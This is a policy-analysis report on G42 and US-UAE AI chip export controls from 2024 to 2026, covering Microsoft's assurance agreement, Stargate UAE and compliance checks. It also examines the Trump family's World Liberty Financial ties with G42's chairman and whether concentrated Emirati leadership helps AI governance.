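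On 4 January 2024, Mike Gallagher, the Republican chairman of the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo asking her to consider export restrictions on G42 and companies linked to it. He cited documents his committee had reviewed and accused G42 of working extensively with Chinese military companies and intelligence services. He also said its chief executive, Peng Xiao, was part of a network of companies that supported the Chinese military. G42 denied any connection with the Chinese government or its military industry. The committee had no power to impose restrictions, and the Commerce Department did not put G42 on its trade blacklist.

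By then G42 had begun to change course. In December 2023 Xiao told the Financial Times that the company could not work with both sides. A senior G42 representative told CSIS that it had sold its stakes in the Chinese technology companies ByteDance, xFusion and Honor the month before. G42 also said it had scrapped Chinese hardware worth between $1.7 billion and $2 billion, though one representative admitted that much of it had already lost much of its value.

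The removal of hardware is the best supported of these steps, because Microsoft officials told CSIS that their staff had seen Huawei equipment being removed and thrown away. The sale of the investments is less convincing. Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that they had moved to Lunate, a new Abu Dhabi investment company. Sheikh Tahnoon, who chairs G42, also oversees Lunate, so the move left the Chinese holdings under the same person.

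G42 is only one Emirati company. In February 2024 the telecoms group e& signed a new agreement with Huawei that covers its data centres, among other things, while also working with Microsoft. A top Emirati official told CSIS that "decoupling" from China was the right word for sensitive technology but not for the rest of the economy. China was still the UAE's largest trading partner.

In late 2025, the Financial Times reported a more serious accusation, based on American intelligence from 2022, that G42 had supplied Huawei with technology the Chinese military used to extend the range of air-to-air missiles. G42 denied it, and outsiders can't check the claim because the intelligence is classified. If the claim is true, the transfer happened before G42 broke with its Chinese partners, so it is better evidence about the company's past than about whether the present controls work.

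### Microsoft's secret agreement with G42

When Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, its president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. G42 agreed to run its AI services on Microsoft's cloud. The companies also signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which is essentially a contract between the two of them, drawn up in consultation with the American and Emirati governments.

The companies describe it as a binding set of promises on security and the responsible use of AI, but they have not published the text. Smith told Reuters in 2024 that Microsoft could impose financial penalties on G42 for breaking its promises and enforce them through arbitration in London.

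Under this arrangement, a private company polices promises that exist largely to reassure the US government. Microsoft is well placed to do it. It has the engineers to inspect a data centre, Smith can read G42's board papers, and Abu Dhabi's leaders cannot dismiss him from Microsoft. But Microsoft also has a large business to protect in the UAE, where it plans to spend $15.2 billion between 2023 and 2029, including the G42 investment and about $10 billion for data centres. If it reported a serious breach, Washington might block the chips that those data centres need.

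### The 2025 AI agreement

In January 2025, during its last days in office, the Biden administration published the AI diffusion rule. It would have limited exports of advanced chips worldwide and controlled the weights of the most powerful closed models. By default, a country like the UAE could have imported roughly 50,000 advanced chips by 2027, with more available under special arrangements.

The Trump administration announced on 12 May 2025 that it would scrap the rule, days before companies had to comply. On 15 May the American and Emirati presidents unveiled plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which would be the largest outside the United States. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42 leads the companies building the campus, and the new framework between the two governments is called the US-UAE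 AI Acceleration Partnership.

Reuters reported that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth for G42 and the rest for American companies. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* concludes that G42 would get far more computing power than the diffusion rule would have allowed. In return, the UAE promised to pay for data centres in the US at least as large as those in the UAE and to bring its security rules closer to American ones.

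The announcement left a lot open. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf* observed at the time that the administration had yet to disclose, or perhaps even decide, crucial terms. The approvals for actual chips came more slowly:

| Date | Who could receive chips | What the approval covered |
|---|---|---|
| Up to January 2025 | Microsoft | Chips equal to 21,500 Nvidia A100s |
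| September 2025 | Microsoft | Nvidia GB300 chips equal to 60,400 A100s |
| November 2025 | G42 | Up to 35,000 GB300 chips or the equivalent |
| July 2026 | UAE government agencies, G42, Core42 and eight American companies | No licence needed and no limit on numbers |

Microsoft's September approval was measured in A100s, a chip that dates from 2020. A GB300 has the computing power of many A100s, so the approval probably covered fewer than 10,000 of the newer chips. G42's approval two months later was several times larger and came with security and reporting requirements, which the Commerce Department called rigorous but did not publish.

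### The July 2026 rule

On 10 July 2026 BIS stopped requiring licences for the most important buyers of advanced chips. The new rule, Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), exempts UAE government agencies, the UAE armed forces, G42, Core42 and eight American companies: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Anthropic is not on the list, which fits its chief executive's reluctance to build data centres in the Gulf.

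BIS gave mostly strategic reasons. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, reports that the reasons included the UAE's role in the American and Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February, its trade with the US, and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment there.

Other buyers in the UAE still need a licence. The exemption for government agencies does not extend to state-owned companies, so TII, a limited liability company, probably has to apply. Its parent, ATRC, is a government body and may be exempt. MGX must apply too, but BIS intends to "favorably review" applications that involve it. ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren objected and called for the Commerce Secretary to testify.

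It is unclear how much of G42 the exemption covers. The rule expressly includes the American companies' subsidiaries, but for G42 it names only the holding company, G42 Cloud Technology and Core42, and leaves out others such as the data centre company Khazna.

An Emirati company can ask BIS to add it to the list. The Commerce Secretary then has 30 days to decide, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The Secretary does not have to consult the Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licences. BIS expects the rule to eliminate only about 50 licence applications a year, but one licence can cover tens of thousands of chips, and each application gave four departments a chance to ask questions.

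G42 and Core42 will lose their exemption on 6 April 2027 unless they "become U.S. companies" by then or BIS approves them again. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) notes that the rule does not define the phrase. It could mean registering in the US, moving the headquarters there or selling most of the shares to Americans. Within days, The Wall Street Journal reported that G42 was considering selling some shares to American investors, according to Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026).

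If G42 only moved its registration to the United States, Sheikh Tahnoon would still be in charge. But American courts and regulators could more easily exercise authority over the company, and new investors would probably want to know who owns the rest of it.

### Stargate UAE

G42 is building Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt project that is the first large part of the planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. OpenAI and Oracle will operate it, and Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank are also partners.

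The partners wanted the first 200 megawatts to be running in 2026. On 8 December Khazna announced that it had finished the two buildings for them (Nagraj 2026, *UAE–US AI Campus*). But according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*, the site was only then entering its commissioning phase, when engineers test the power, cooling and computers. The finished buildings account for only 4 per cent of the campus's planned capacity, and none of that capacity was clearly in regular use by early December.

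A GB300 chip needs very roughly 2 kilowatts, including its share of the servers, network and cooling. At that rate, the first two buildings could hold about 100,000 chips and the full campus about 2.5 million. The 35,000 chips that BIS approved for G42 in November 2025 would have filled about a third of the two buildings. OpenAI and Oracle no longer need licences to fill the rest. The official figures cover approvals and do not show how many chips have reached the site.

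The UAE may also split up the campus. Iranian missiles and drones damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March 2026, and in April Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate as a target. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that planners now want a network of smaller sites across the country. Some would be underground, with air defences around them, and the most sensitive military computing could go inside mountains. Reuters could not establish whether anyone had approved the new plan. Smaller sites would be harder for Iran to destroy but also harder for American officials to inspect, especially if some did military work.

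### Who checks that G42 keeps its promises

The CSIS group toured a G42 data centre in late 2024, where G42 and Microsoft representatives said that the physical security controls matched normal American commercial standards. The visitors found no reason to doubt this, but they asked whether commercial security would be enough against a foreign intelligence service, in the UAE or in America. They could not determine that from one guided tour. G42 has since developed stricter rules, which it calls a Regulated Technology Environment, for its American chips. The detailed requirements it agreed with the US government are not public.

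Customer screening means finding out who is renting the chips and why. When the two governments announced the campus, they promised strict "know your customer" checks, like those banks use against money laundering. In practice, the cloud provider does the checking. Microsoft screens its own customers, and Core42 screens those who rent from G42. BIS can investigate if it suspects a mistake, but it would first have to learn about the customer.

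The governments also said they would reserve the campus's computing power for large American cloud companies and other approved providers. This limits who may run the chips more than who may use them, since the providers rent them out to others. For example, TII might need a licence to buy advanced chips, but it could probably rent them from Core42, because US rules have mostly treated rented computing power as a service rather than an export.

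BIS closed part of this gap in November 2026. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). According to BIS (2026), officials at the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule to stop Chinese companies from getting round the chip restrictions by renting computers in other countries. The rule probably applies to G42 despite the July exemption, which does not override controls on how buyers use the chips.

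Audits are harder to assess. G42's November 2025 approval required it to report to the US government, and Microsoft can presumably inspect G42's compliance under their agreement, but neither the reports nor the results of any inspection are public. American exporters also have duties, and Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) advises them to continue checking buyers against sanctions lists, asking about the intended use and keeping records.

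US officials have some access through the BIS officer in the UAE, who works with the Emirati authorities to monitor sensitive goods. The officer can ask to see whether chips are where the exporter said they would be. A visit to a military site would presumably need the UAE's consent, which might have to come from the national security adviser, who also chairs G42.

The July rule makes all these controls less certain because it does not require guards, customer checks or audits when G42 buys new chips. The conditions on earlier licences should still apply to the chips G42 received under them, and a private agreement may extend those conditions to new chips. Morgan Lewis expects the earlier security measures to shape what American officials want from other companies in the region, but an expectation is weaker than a licence condition, which BIS can enforce with a fine.

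### What the conditions leave out

The table compares the published US rules with some of the dangers that might worry an outside examiner.

| Danger | Do the published rules cover it? |
|---|---|
| Someone ships the chips from the UAE to China | Yes, this needs a separate licence |
| A Chinese company rents the chips over the internet | Yes, if the amount is "significant" |
| Spies steal a model's weights from a data centre | Only through security conditions that are mostly secret |
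| A buyer plans to use the chips to make biological weapons | Yes, if the exporter knows about it |
| A developer trains a general model that turns out to be good at hacking | No |
| A developer starts a very large training run | No, it does not have to tell anyone |
| The UAE government uses the chips to watch its own residents | No specific ban |

Export controls deal with who gets a product and what they intend to do with it. They are poorly suited to dangerous general-purpose models, because the developer may intend no harm. If G42 trained a model on its American chips and found that the model could break into power stations, G42's own safety framework would apply, but no published US export rule would require G42 to tell BIS or prohibit the company from publishing the weights.

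The diffusion rule would have come closer to addressing this problem by controlling the weights of very powerful closed models, but it would not have required safety tests. In July 2026 a senior BIS official told Congress that the administration no longer planned to replace the rule. This fits the administration's wider approach. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Gamble* describes Vice President JD Vance making clear in February 2025 that the administration would abandon Biden's focus on AI safety. Microsoft's agreement with G42 might include safety tests under the heading of responsible AI, but outsiders cannot confirm this while the text is secret.

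Domestic surveillance is a more immediate concern, given the UAE's record. According to CSIS, G42 reportedly took over large parts of DarkMatter after the hacking scandal. *Silicon Sandstorms*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, warns that Gulf governments could use American AI for surveillance, repression or military purposes. Inkstick's *As Trump Embraces AI in the UAE* calls the country one of the world's leading digital police states.

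The July rule weakens what protection there was. BIS can consider human rights when it reviews a licence application, but there is no such review for a ministry that no longer needs a licence. The rule also lets UAE government agencies receive many goods that the US controls for "crime control" reasons without individual licences. That category exists partly to keep police equipment away from governments that abuse human rights.

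American cloud companies can still refuse such work under their own terms. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military unit after The Guardian reported that the unit was using them for mass surveillance of Palestinians. But Microsoft acted only after a press investigation, which would be much riskier for a journalist in the UAE. The ministry could also buy its own chips or rent them from G42.

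### Are the controls strong enough?

Supporters of the exports argue that an AI data centre is hard to smuggle. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI when the campus deal was announced, said in 2025 that server racks were so large and heavy that an inspector could simply count them. He had a good point about diversion, because the newest chips come in racks that weigh well over a tonne and need special cooling. A few thousand missing chips would leave an obvious gap, and the American companies that will run much of the campus would notice it.

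Counting racks does not show who is using them, though. Suppose a Singapore company secretly owned by a Chinese firm rents 5,000 chips from Core42. Every chip would still be in Abu Dhabi, so an inspector would find nothing wrong. Core42 would have to uncover the true owner from company records or notice suspicious use, and it would lose a customer if it did. The November rule gives Core42 a much stronger reason to look, because G42 could lose its supply of chips over a violation.

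The UAE also has its own reasons to comply with the controls. It has spent billions of dollars on a campus that depends on American chips, and it will need newer ones every few years. G42's removal of Huawei equipment shows that this kind of pressure can work. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, argues that the July rule will strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). He has an obvious interest in saying so, but sales to approved companies might well be easier to monitor than sales through middlemen.

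Critics doubt that Washington has used its leverage well. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, find it unclear what the United States got in return for relaxing its controls. After its visit, CSIS had advised that Washington could support Microsoft-led projects but should be wary of endorsing the UAE's broader ambitions, because G42 wanted 10 to 100 times more data centre capacity than its Microsoft agreement provided. The July rule instead gave G42 unlimited access in its own name.

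The stricter policy had problems too. *Trump's Seismic, Irrevocable Middle East AI Shift*, from Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy, expresses doubt that exporting so much powerful technology makes the region more stable, but says it is fair to question whether Biden's restrictions would have worked. AI is useful for almost everything, so a government cannot restrict only its dangerous uses as easily as it can with missile parts. If the US had refused to sell, the UAE might have built its data centres with Chinese equipment, and American officials would have had no say over them.

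The controls can probably stop large numbers of chips from being sent to China. They are less reliable against hidden remote customers and foreign spies, and they barely address the safety of the models G42 trains. When G42's exemption runs out in April 2027, BIS could ask for published security rules, outside audits or tests for dangerous abilities before it approves the company again. But it could bargain only over future chips, because G42 would keep the ones it already had.

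## Do business ties between Emirati and American leaders weaken US scrutiny?

Sheikh Tahnoon, who chairs G42 and MGX, does business with the family of the US president, whose government decides which chips G42 can buy. In January 2025 an Abu Dhabi company that he backs agreed to pay $500 million for 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. A few months later, MGX used World Liberty's digital currency to pay for a $2 billion investment. No public evidence shows that either deal changed a decision about chips, but the ties make the US government less independent when it scrutinises G42. Democrats in Congress have asked questions since May 2025 but have lacked the power to demand answers. They will gain that power in January 2027, when they take control of the House of Representatives.

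### The 49 per cent stake

The Trumps launched World Liberty in October 2024. The company lists the president, his three sons, Steve Witkoff and two of Witkoff's sons among its co-founders. Witkoff is now the US special envoy to the Middle East.

The Wall Street Journal revealed the Emirati stake on 31 January 2026. It reported that Eric Trump, the president's son, had signed the deal with Sheikh Tahnoon's representatives on 16 January 2025, four days before his father took office. The buyer was the company Aryam Investment 1. According to Bloomberg News' *Abu Dhabi royal bought stake in Trump’s Crypto venture, WSJ reports* (2026), the newspaper relied on company documents and people familiar with the matter. The first instalment was $250 million, of which $187 million went to Trump family entities and at least $31 million was due to entities linked to Witkoff's family.

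The deal is also linked to G42. Weiss (2026), in *How a ‘spy sheikh’ bought 49% of the Trump family’s flagship crypto*, reports that the two men who signed for the Emirati side hold top positions at G42 and that another senior G42 executive advises World Liberty. Crypto News Australia's *UAE-Backed Fund Bought 49% of Trump-Linked Crypto Firm* adds that the deal gave G42 executives seats on World Liberty's board.

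World Liberty confirmed the sale to Weiss, so there is little doubt that it happened. According to *State of WLFI* (WLFireside, 2026), a blog that is very critical of the company, World Liberty's lawyers told a federal court in August 2026 that part of the company's ownership chain runs to the UAE. They were arguing that the court had no jurisdiction over a crypto investor's lawsuit. The filing gives no percentages, so the details of the stake still come mostly from the Journal's reporting.

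The price valued World Liberty at about $1 billion. Its only product at the time was a crypto token, and Ledger Insights' *Trump linked crypto venture World Liberty sold 49% stake* notes that Aryam got no rights to that token. The price could therefore be seen as a payment for goodwill, although the stake may also turn out to be a good investment. By August 2026 people held about $4 billion of USD1, the digital currency that World Liberty launched in March 2025. If World Liberty earned 4 per cent interest on the money backing USD1, it would receive $160 million a year before costs, and a 49 per cent share would be about $78 million. But nobody could have counted on this income in January 2025.

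The Block's *UAE ‘spy sheikh’ takes 49% stake in Trump family’s bank venture* (2026) relays a second Journal report, which found that Sheikh Tahnoon and other investors now also hold 49 per cent of the holding company for a bank that World Liberty wants to open. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates national banks, had given the bank preliminary approval a few weeks earlier. Another US regulator therefore has to judge a company owned partly by the president's family and partly by the UAE's national security adviser.

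### How the Binance payment earns interest

A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer promises to exchange for a fixed amount of ordinary money, usually one dollar. Government bonds and similar safe assets back USD1, World Liberty's stablecoin (TechCentral.ie, *‘Spy sheikh’ from the UAE buys shares*, 2026).

In March 2025 MGX announced that it would invest $2 billion in Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. On 1 May the public learned that it would pay in USD1. In a payment like this, the investor hands over $2 billion in dollars and receives 2 billion tokens, which it passes to Binance. The issuer puts the dollars into bonds and keeps the interest for as long as Binance holds the tokens. At an interest rate of 4.1 per cent, this gives:

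$2 billion × 0.041 = $82 million a year

The same figure appears in a lawsuit over the payment. *서클 주주가 트럼프를 고소했다…UAE 20억 달러 거래로 USDC가 밀렸다는 주장* (채, 2026) reports the claim that the deal cost Circle, which issues a rival stablecoin, up to $82 million a year.

The issuer has to return the $2 billion when Binance cashes in the tokens, so World Liberty's gain depends on Binance as much as on MGX. World Liberty would have earned about $225,000 if Binance had cashed them in after one day, and the full $82 million if Binance kept them for a year. Binance also had its own dealings with the US government. The Securities and Exchange Commission dropped a case against it, and President Trump pardoned its founder, Changpeng Zhao. Binance, MGX, both or neither could therefore have been doing the Trump family a favour.

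If World Liberty's shareholders split the $82 million of interest according to their stakes, about $40 million would go to the Emirati side. MGX's chairman would then have gained personally from MGX's choice of currency for the payment. MGX's other investors might want to know whether he took part in that choice.

### The dates beside the chip decisions

| Date | Business ties | US decisions |
|---|---|---|
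| 16 January 2025 | Aryam agrees to buy 49% of World Liberty | – |
| March 2025 | MGX announces its investment in Binance | – |
| 1 May 2025 | The public learns that MGX will pay in USD1 | – |
| 12–15 May 2025 | – | The Trump administration says it will scrap the limits on chip exports and unveils the Abu Dhabi campus |
| November 2025 | – | BIS approves up to 35,000 chips for G42 |
| 31 January 2026 | The Journal reveals the 49% stake | – |
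| July 2026 | – | BIS lets G42 buy chips without a licence |
| August 2026 | The Journal reports the stake in the planned bank | – |

The Trump family had a financial relationship with G42's chairman before the administration made any of these chip decisions. The public did not know about the 49 per cent stake when the administration made its May and November 2025 decisions.

The business ties don't prove that Emirati money caused the administration's decisions on chip exports. Abu Dhabi had wanted more chips for years, and the administration had other reasons to sell them, including competition with China. It scrapped the export limits for every country, not only the UAE. In November 2025 it approved chips for a Saudi company as well as for G42, though that comparison is imperfect because the president's relatives also have business ties to Saudi Arabia. The administration might well have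 made the same decisions on the same dates without the Emirati money.

Internal government memos would be better evidence, because they could show whether security officials objected to the sales, who overruled them and why. Messages between Witkoff and Sheikh Tahnoon could also show whether they ever discussed chips and World Liberty together.

A New York Times investigation in September 2025 found no evidence of an explicit exchange of favours, but did find previously unreported overlaps between the chip and crypto deals, according to CryptoSlate's *Democratic Senators demand probe of Trump officials over WLFI UAE deal*. Witkoff had argued for chip exports to the UAE while his family's company was getting the Binance business. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and crypto, had joined the chip talks despite colleagues' worries about conflicts of interest. The newspaper did not yet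 know about the 49 per cent stake.

### What the two sides say

World Liberty's spokesman, David Wachsman, called any link between the stake and the chip decisions "100% false". He said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump family crypto firm sold major stake to UAE investment firm* (2026) that Trump and Witkoff had no role in the sale and had not been involved in the company since taking office. He also argued that a private American company should not face special rules when it raises money. The Defiant reports that Trump has said he did not know about the deal when his son signed it.

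The White House says there are no conflicts of interest because the president's assets are in a trust that his children manage. Its counsel at the time, David Warrington, said that the president stays out of business deals that would affect his constitutional duties, and that Witkoff stays out of official matters that could affect his finances. A person close to Witkoff told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Witkoff was briefed on the G42 negotiations but did not take part in them. This is hard to reconcile with The New York Times' finding that Witkoff argued for the exports, unless he did so outside the negotiations.

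The trust is a weak answer because it affects who manages the assets, not who profits from them, and a president can hardly avoid knowing that his family owns World Liberty. One family company that holds part of World Liberty reported more than $590 million of income for 2025, according to Trump's financial disclosure, which is cited in a July 2026 letter on crypto ethics published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). The main federal conflict-of-interest law does not apply to the president, so he may be right that he has broken no ethics rule and still have a conflict in the ordinary sense.

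The Emirati side has said less in public. G42 did not immediately respond to Weiss's questions about the stake. Binance's chief executive, Richard Teng, gave the clearest comment on the Binance payment. He said that MGX decided to use USD1 and that Binance had given World Liberty no special treatment, according to FintecDaily's *Circle 股东、孙宇晨先后起诉，特朗普家族加密生意 WLFI 争议不断* (2026).

Senator Elizabeth Warren, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, called the stake "corruption, plain and simple". Five senior Senate Democrats, including Warren, made a more careful case in a letter of 23 June 2026 (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). They pointed to the chips for G42, $1.4 billion of arms sales to the UAE in May 2025 and MGX's stake in TikTok, which they said it got at a bargain price. But they asked Congress to find out "whether" the investment influenced these decisions. That question fits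 the evidence better than Warren's accusation does.

### Eighteen months of letters

Within days of the USD1 announcement, Democrats demanded an inquiry by the Office of Government Ethics, and Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer told colleagues to withhold support for a stablecoin bill until they could change it, Axios' *Congress erupts over Trump's billion-dollar crypto deal* (2025) reported. Senator Chris Murphy introduced a bill to stop presidents and other senior officials from issuing their own crypto tokens and other financial assets. The stablecoin bill became law in July 2025, and World Liberty kept its business.

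In June 2025 Warren and Senator Jeff Merkley wrote to World Liberty. On 23 September Warren and Senator Elissa Slotkin asked three federal watchdogs, including acting inspectors general, to investigate Witkoff and Sacks. Inspectors general look for misconduct inside government departments and can read internal records that are not open to journalists. But the president can dismiss them, and he had removed more than a dozen in his first week back in office. It is unclear whether any of the three watchdogs opened an investigation.

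Senators then asked about Witkoff's own holdings. Fortune (2025) reported in October that he still owned World Liberty's cryptocurrency and shares in a company linked to it. In February 2026, after the Journal's report, Representative Ro Khanna started an inquiry into the Emirati money.

The senators' June 2026 letter asked five Republican committee chairmen to hold hearings at which officials would testify under oath. The chairmen did not have to agree. The Democrats asked again in July, after Trump's financial disclosure showed that unnamed "Third Parties" owned part of World Liberty, according to Senator Wyden's office (*Wyden, Senate Democratic Leaders Blast Trump Family Greed Following New Financial Disclosures*). A wider crypto bill with ethics rules for presidents failed in the Senate in September. According to WLFireside, the last version would still have let the president keep the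 value of his holdings in a blind trust.

None of these inquiries could compel answers, because the majority party controls each committee's hearings and subpoenas, which are legal orders to testify or hand over documents. The Democrats, who were in the minority, could write to World Liberty, but it did not have to give them any information.

A private lawsuit offers another route to scrutiny. On 22 October 2026 a Circle shareholder sued Trump, World Liberty and Witkoff on the company's behalf, claiming that the two Emirati deals broke the constitutional ban on payments to the president from foreign states. The shareholder seeks damages and details of any other foreign crypto payments to Trump. Henderson (2026) reports in *Trump Crypto Lawsuit Targets $2B in UAE Deals* that World Liberty says it follows all US laws. Circle says it did not start the case. The shareholder may struggle to prove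 that MGX would otherwise have used Circle's stablecoin. But if the case survives, a judge could order World Liberty to disclose documents.

### What the midterm elections changed

The Democrats won the House on 3 November 2026. WLFireside reported the next day that they had also won the Senate, which would let some of the senators who had requested hearings call them.

On 18 November, Robert Garcia, the Democrat who expects to chair the House Oversight Committee, sent a set of letters telling people to preserve their records. House Oversight Democrats' *Incoming Oversight Chairman Robert Garcia Launches Document Preservation Letters* (2026) lists Donald Trump Jr. and Eric Trump among the recipients and names World Liberty as a subject in both cases. The letters do not yet require anyone to hand over documents, but they make it harder for recipients to say later that they deleted something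 by accident. The House Oversight Democrats (2026) told Donald Trump Jr. that House rules let the committee investigate "any matter" at "any time".

The White House has signalled that it will resist Democrats' investigations. Its new counsel, Will Scharf, warned Garcia on 9 November that they "may cross the line into blatant criminality". NPR's *House Democrat warns 13 Trump allies to save their records* (2026) notes that legal experts broadly reject this because Congress has clear authority to oversee the government. On the day Garcia's letters came out, Scharf effectively dismissed Democrats' requests for the rest of 2026 on the grounds that they were not yet in the majority, according to Associated Press' *US Democrats prepare probes into Trump family, administration* (2026).

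From January a House committee could subpoena World Liberty, its bankers and Eric Trump, who are all in the United States. It could also demand the government's internal advice on the chip sales and BIS's unpublished licence conditions. The administration might fight such demands in court for months or years. Sheikh Tahnoon and Aryam are in Abu Dhabi, where a congressional subpoena has little practical force, so the Emirati side may stay hidden even if the committee uncovers the American side.

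The House can't cancel a chip approval by itself. It can pass a bill, but the president can veto it, and the Democrats don't have the votes to override him (Gioino, 2026, *‘Lawyer up’*). Garcia has a political interest in embarrassing Trump before the next election, so his committee's documents and sworn testimony will deserve more trust than its press releases.

### Relying on Washington

The US president's family now shares ownership of World Liberty with G42's chairman, and the president can make the final decision when US departments disagree about a chip licence. This weakens the case that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is a strong examiner of G42, even though BIS does not answer to Abu Dhabi.

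Suppose a BIS official finds that Core42 has rented thousands of chips to a Chinese company behind a false name. The normal response would be a large fine or a halt to new shipments. Knowing that this could anger a business partner of the president's family, the official could choose a quiet warning instead, even if nobody had made a threat. The official might also do the job properly, and there is no evidence that anyone at BIS has gone easy on G42. But outsiders can't check, because BIS publishes so little about its licences.

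A 49 per cent stake with board seats might well give a foreign investor enough control to trigger a review by CFIUS, the US committee that screens foreign investments. But the committee's members work for the president, whose family sold the stake.

The United States still has examiners that the president does not control, including newspapers, courts and soon at least one house of Congress. They have already exposed much of this, which Emirati institutions probably could not have done. But none of them grants chip licences or inspects data centres in Abu Dhabi. For that work, G42's main outside examiner is the US executive branch, and a single private deal can give the president a financial interest in going easy on the company. The European Commission and foreign AI safety institutes have less power over G42, but they don't answer to the US president.

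## What is gained and lost when the same leaders build, fund and regulate AI?

Abu Dhabi's leaders can approve projects quickly, plan decades ahead and make a company such as G42 change course without going to court. But this arrangement also removes most of the people who would have a reason to tell them they are wrong. The UAE regulates nuclear power differently. One state company builds and owns the reactors, a federal regulator licenses them, and foreign experts review the regulator's work. The regulator is separate from the company, though not independent of the rulers. The UAE has no similar regulator for AI.

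### Speed and long plans

Omar Al Olama, the Minister of State for AI, has argued for years that the UAE's form of government is an advantage. He told Fortune (2023) that "political structures or demographics" keep most countries from deploying technology quickly, and that the UAE has neither problem. In Aletihad's *UAE among fastest nations to deploy AI* (2024), he named unparalleled speed of deployment as one of the country's three guiding principles for AI.

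Speed could also make AI safer. Models improve within months, and a parliament that debates a bill for three years may regulate systems that nobody uses any more. A few leaders who understand the technology could issue a rule within weeks of learning about a new danger.

Having the same leaders build, fund and regulate AI works only if they are as quick with safeguards as with data centres, and their record is mixed. The government regulated federal bodies' use of AI in the same year that it decided to move public services to AI agents, but left its data protection law without regulations for years. Ray, Pan and Brens (2026) give the UAE 3.5 points out of 5 for institutional agility but 2.5 for its ethics guidelines and how it carries them out in *The new playbook for AI leadership*, a study from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. They conclude that this agility has advantages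 but leaves less room for public debate and independent oversight. Google paid for the study and the UAE embassy supports the centre that produced it, so its criticism of the UAE is more persuasive than its praise.

The case for long-term planning is stronger. In MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, Hakim Hacid of TII credits the country's progress to "deliberate long-term planning". The national AI strategy runs from 2017 to 2031, as part of wider plans that extend to 2071. Al Olama has held his post since 2017, while the United States has had three administrations and changing rules on chip exports. "As a partner we need stability," an Emirati official told CSIS. A government that expects to be in power for decades can also fund safety research that takes ten years to produce results.

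But the plan's main targets are economic. Government strategists told CSIS that they want AI to provide 20 per cent of the country's non-oil GDP by 2031. An official who delays a model for safety reasons could make that target harder to meet, and no similar target rewards officials for preventing accidents. Leaders can pursue a fifty-year plan without voters interrupting it, but this also means that voters cannot correct it.

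### One point of contact

Foreign governments like to negotiate with leaders who can carry out what they agree to. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists centralised governance among the reasons the UAE and Saudi Arabia became early partners for American AI projects. When American officials wanted G42 to leave China, they could speak to Sheikh Tahnoon about both the company and the government. A leader who could commit the whole country in one meeting would also be very useful if governments ever needed to agree quickly on pausing a dangerous kind of model.

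In practice the UAE has several points of contact. Al Olama leads federal AI policy, Sheikh Tahnoon leads Abu Dhabi's, and Dubai's crown prince has appointed 22 chief AI officers. Ray and colleagues find that the real authority of such officers varies.

A single contact can also control what foreigners learn. G42 could truthfully tell American visitors that it had sold its Chinese investments without mentioning that the new owner was Lunate. A separate regulator might have pointed out who oversaw Lunate.

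### Too few experts to go round

A small country may not have enough AI experts to staff both its developers and a regulator. Ray and colleagues cite a Stanford index that ranks the UAE 26th of 32 countries for concentration of AI talent. If only a few dozen people there can judge whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, TII, G42 and MBZUAI probably employ most of them. Hacid argues that AI governance "is not just about oversight" but also about connecting institutions, and a council where engineers and officials meet connects them.

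This is a good reason for a regulator to consult the developers' engineers, but not for the chairman of G42 to lead the council that makes AI policy, since he isn't needed to run the tests. The UAE, where foreigners make up 89 per cent of the population, could also hire examiners from abroad.

The UAE has set up a regulator for a new industry before. In 2009 it had no nuclear power industry, so it chose William Travers, a former executive director of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, as the first head of its nuclear regulator, according to Zawya (2009). By March 2026 the regulator had 245 employees, and Aletihad (2026) reported that 79 per cent of them were Emirati.

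### Orders instead of lawsuits

An American official who wants to stop a company from releasing a dangerous model needs a law that allows it, and the company can fight the decision in court for months. In Abu Dhabi, Sheikh Tahnoon can tell G42 to wait, and the government can do the same with TII. This speed may be the best argument for having the same leaders build, fund and regulate AI, because nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

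Some evidence suggests that the leaders would use this power. G42 scrapped expensive Chinese hardware, and CSIS found that Emirati officials accepted the need to break with Chinese AI technology even if doing so hurt Emirati companies. One foreign official told CSIS that Sheikh Tahnoon believes AI will soon be able to do any job at a human level. If so, he has more reason than most people both to take AI's dangers seriously and to develop it quickly.

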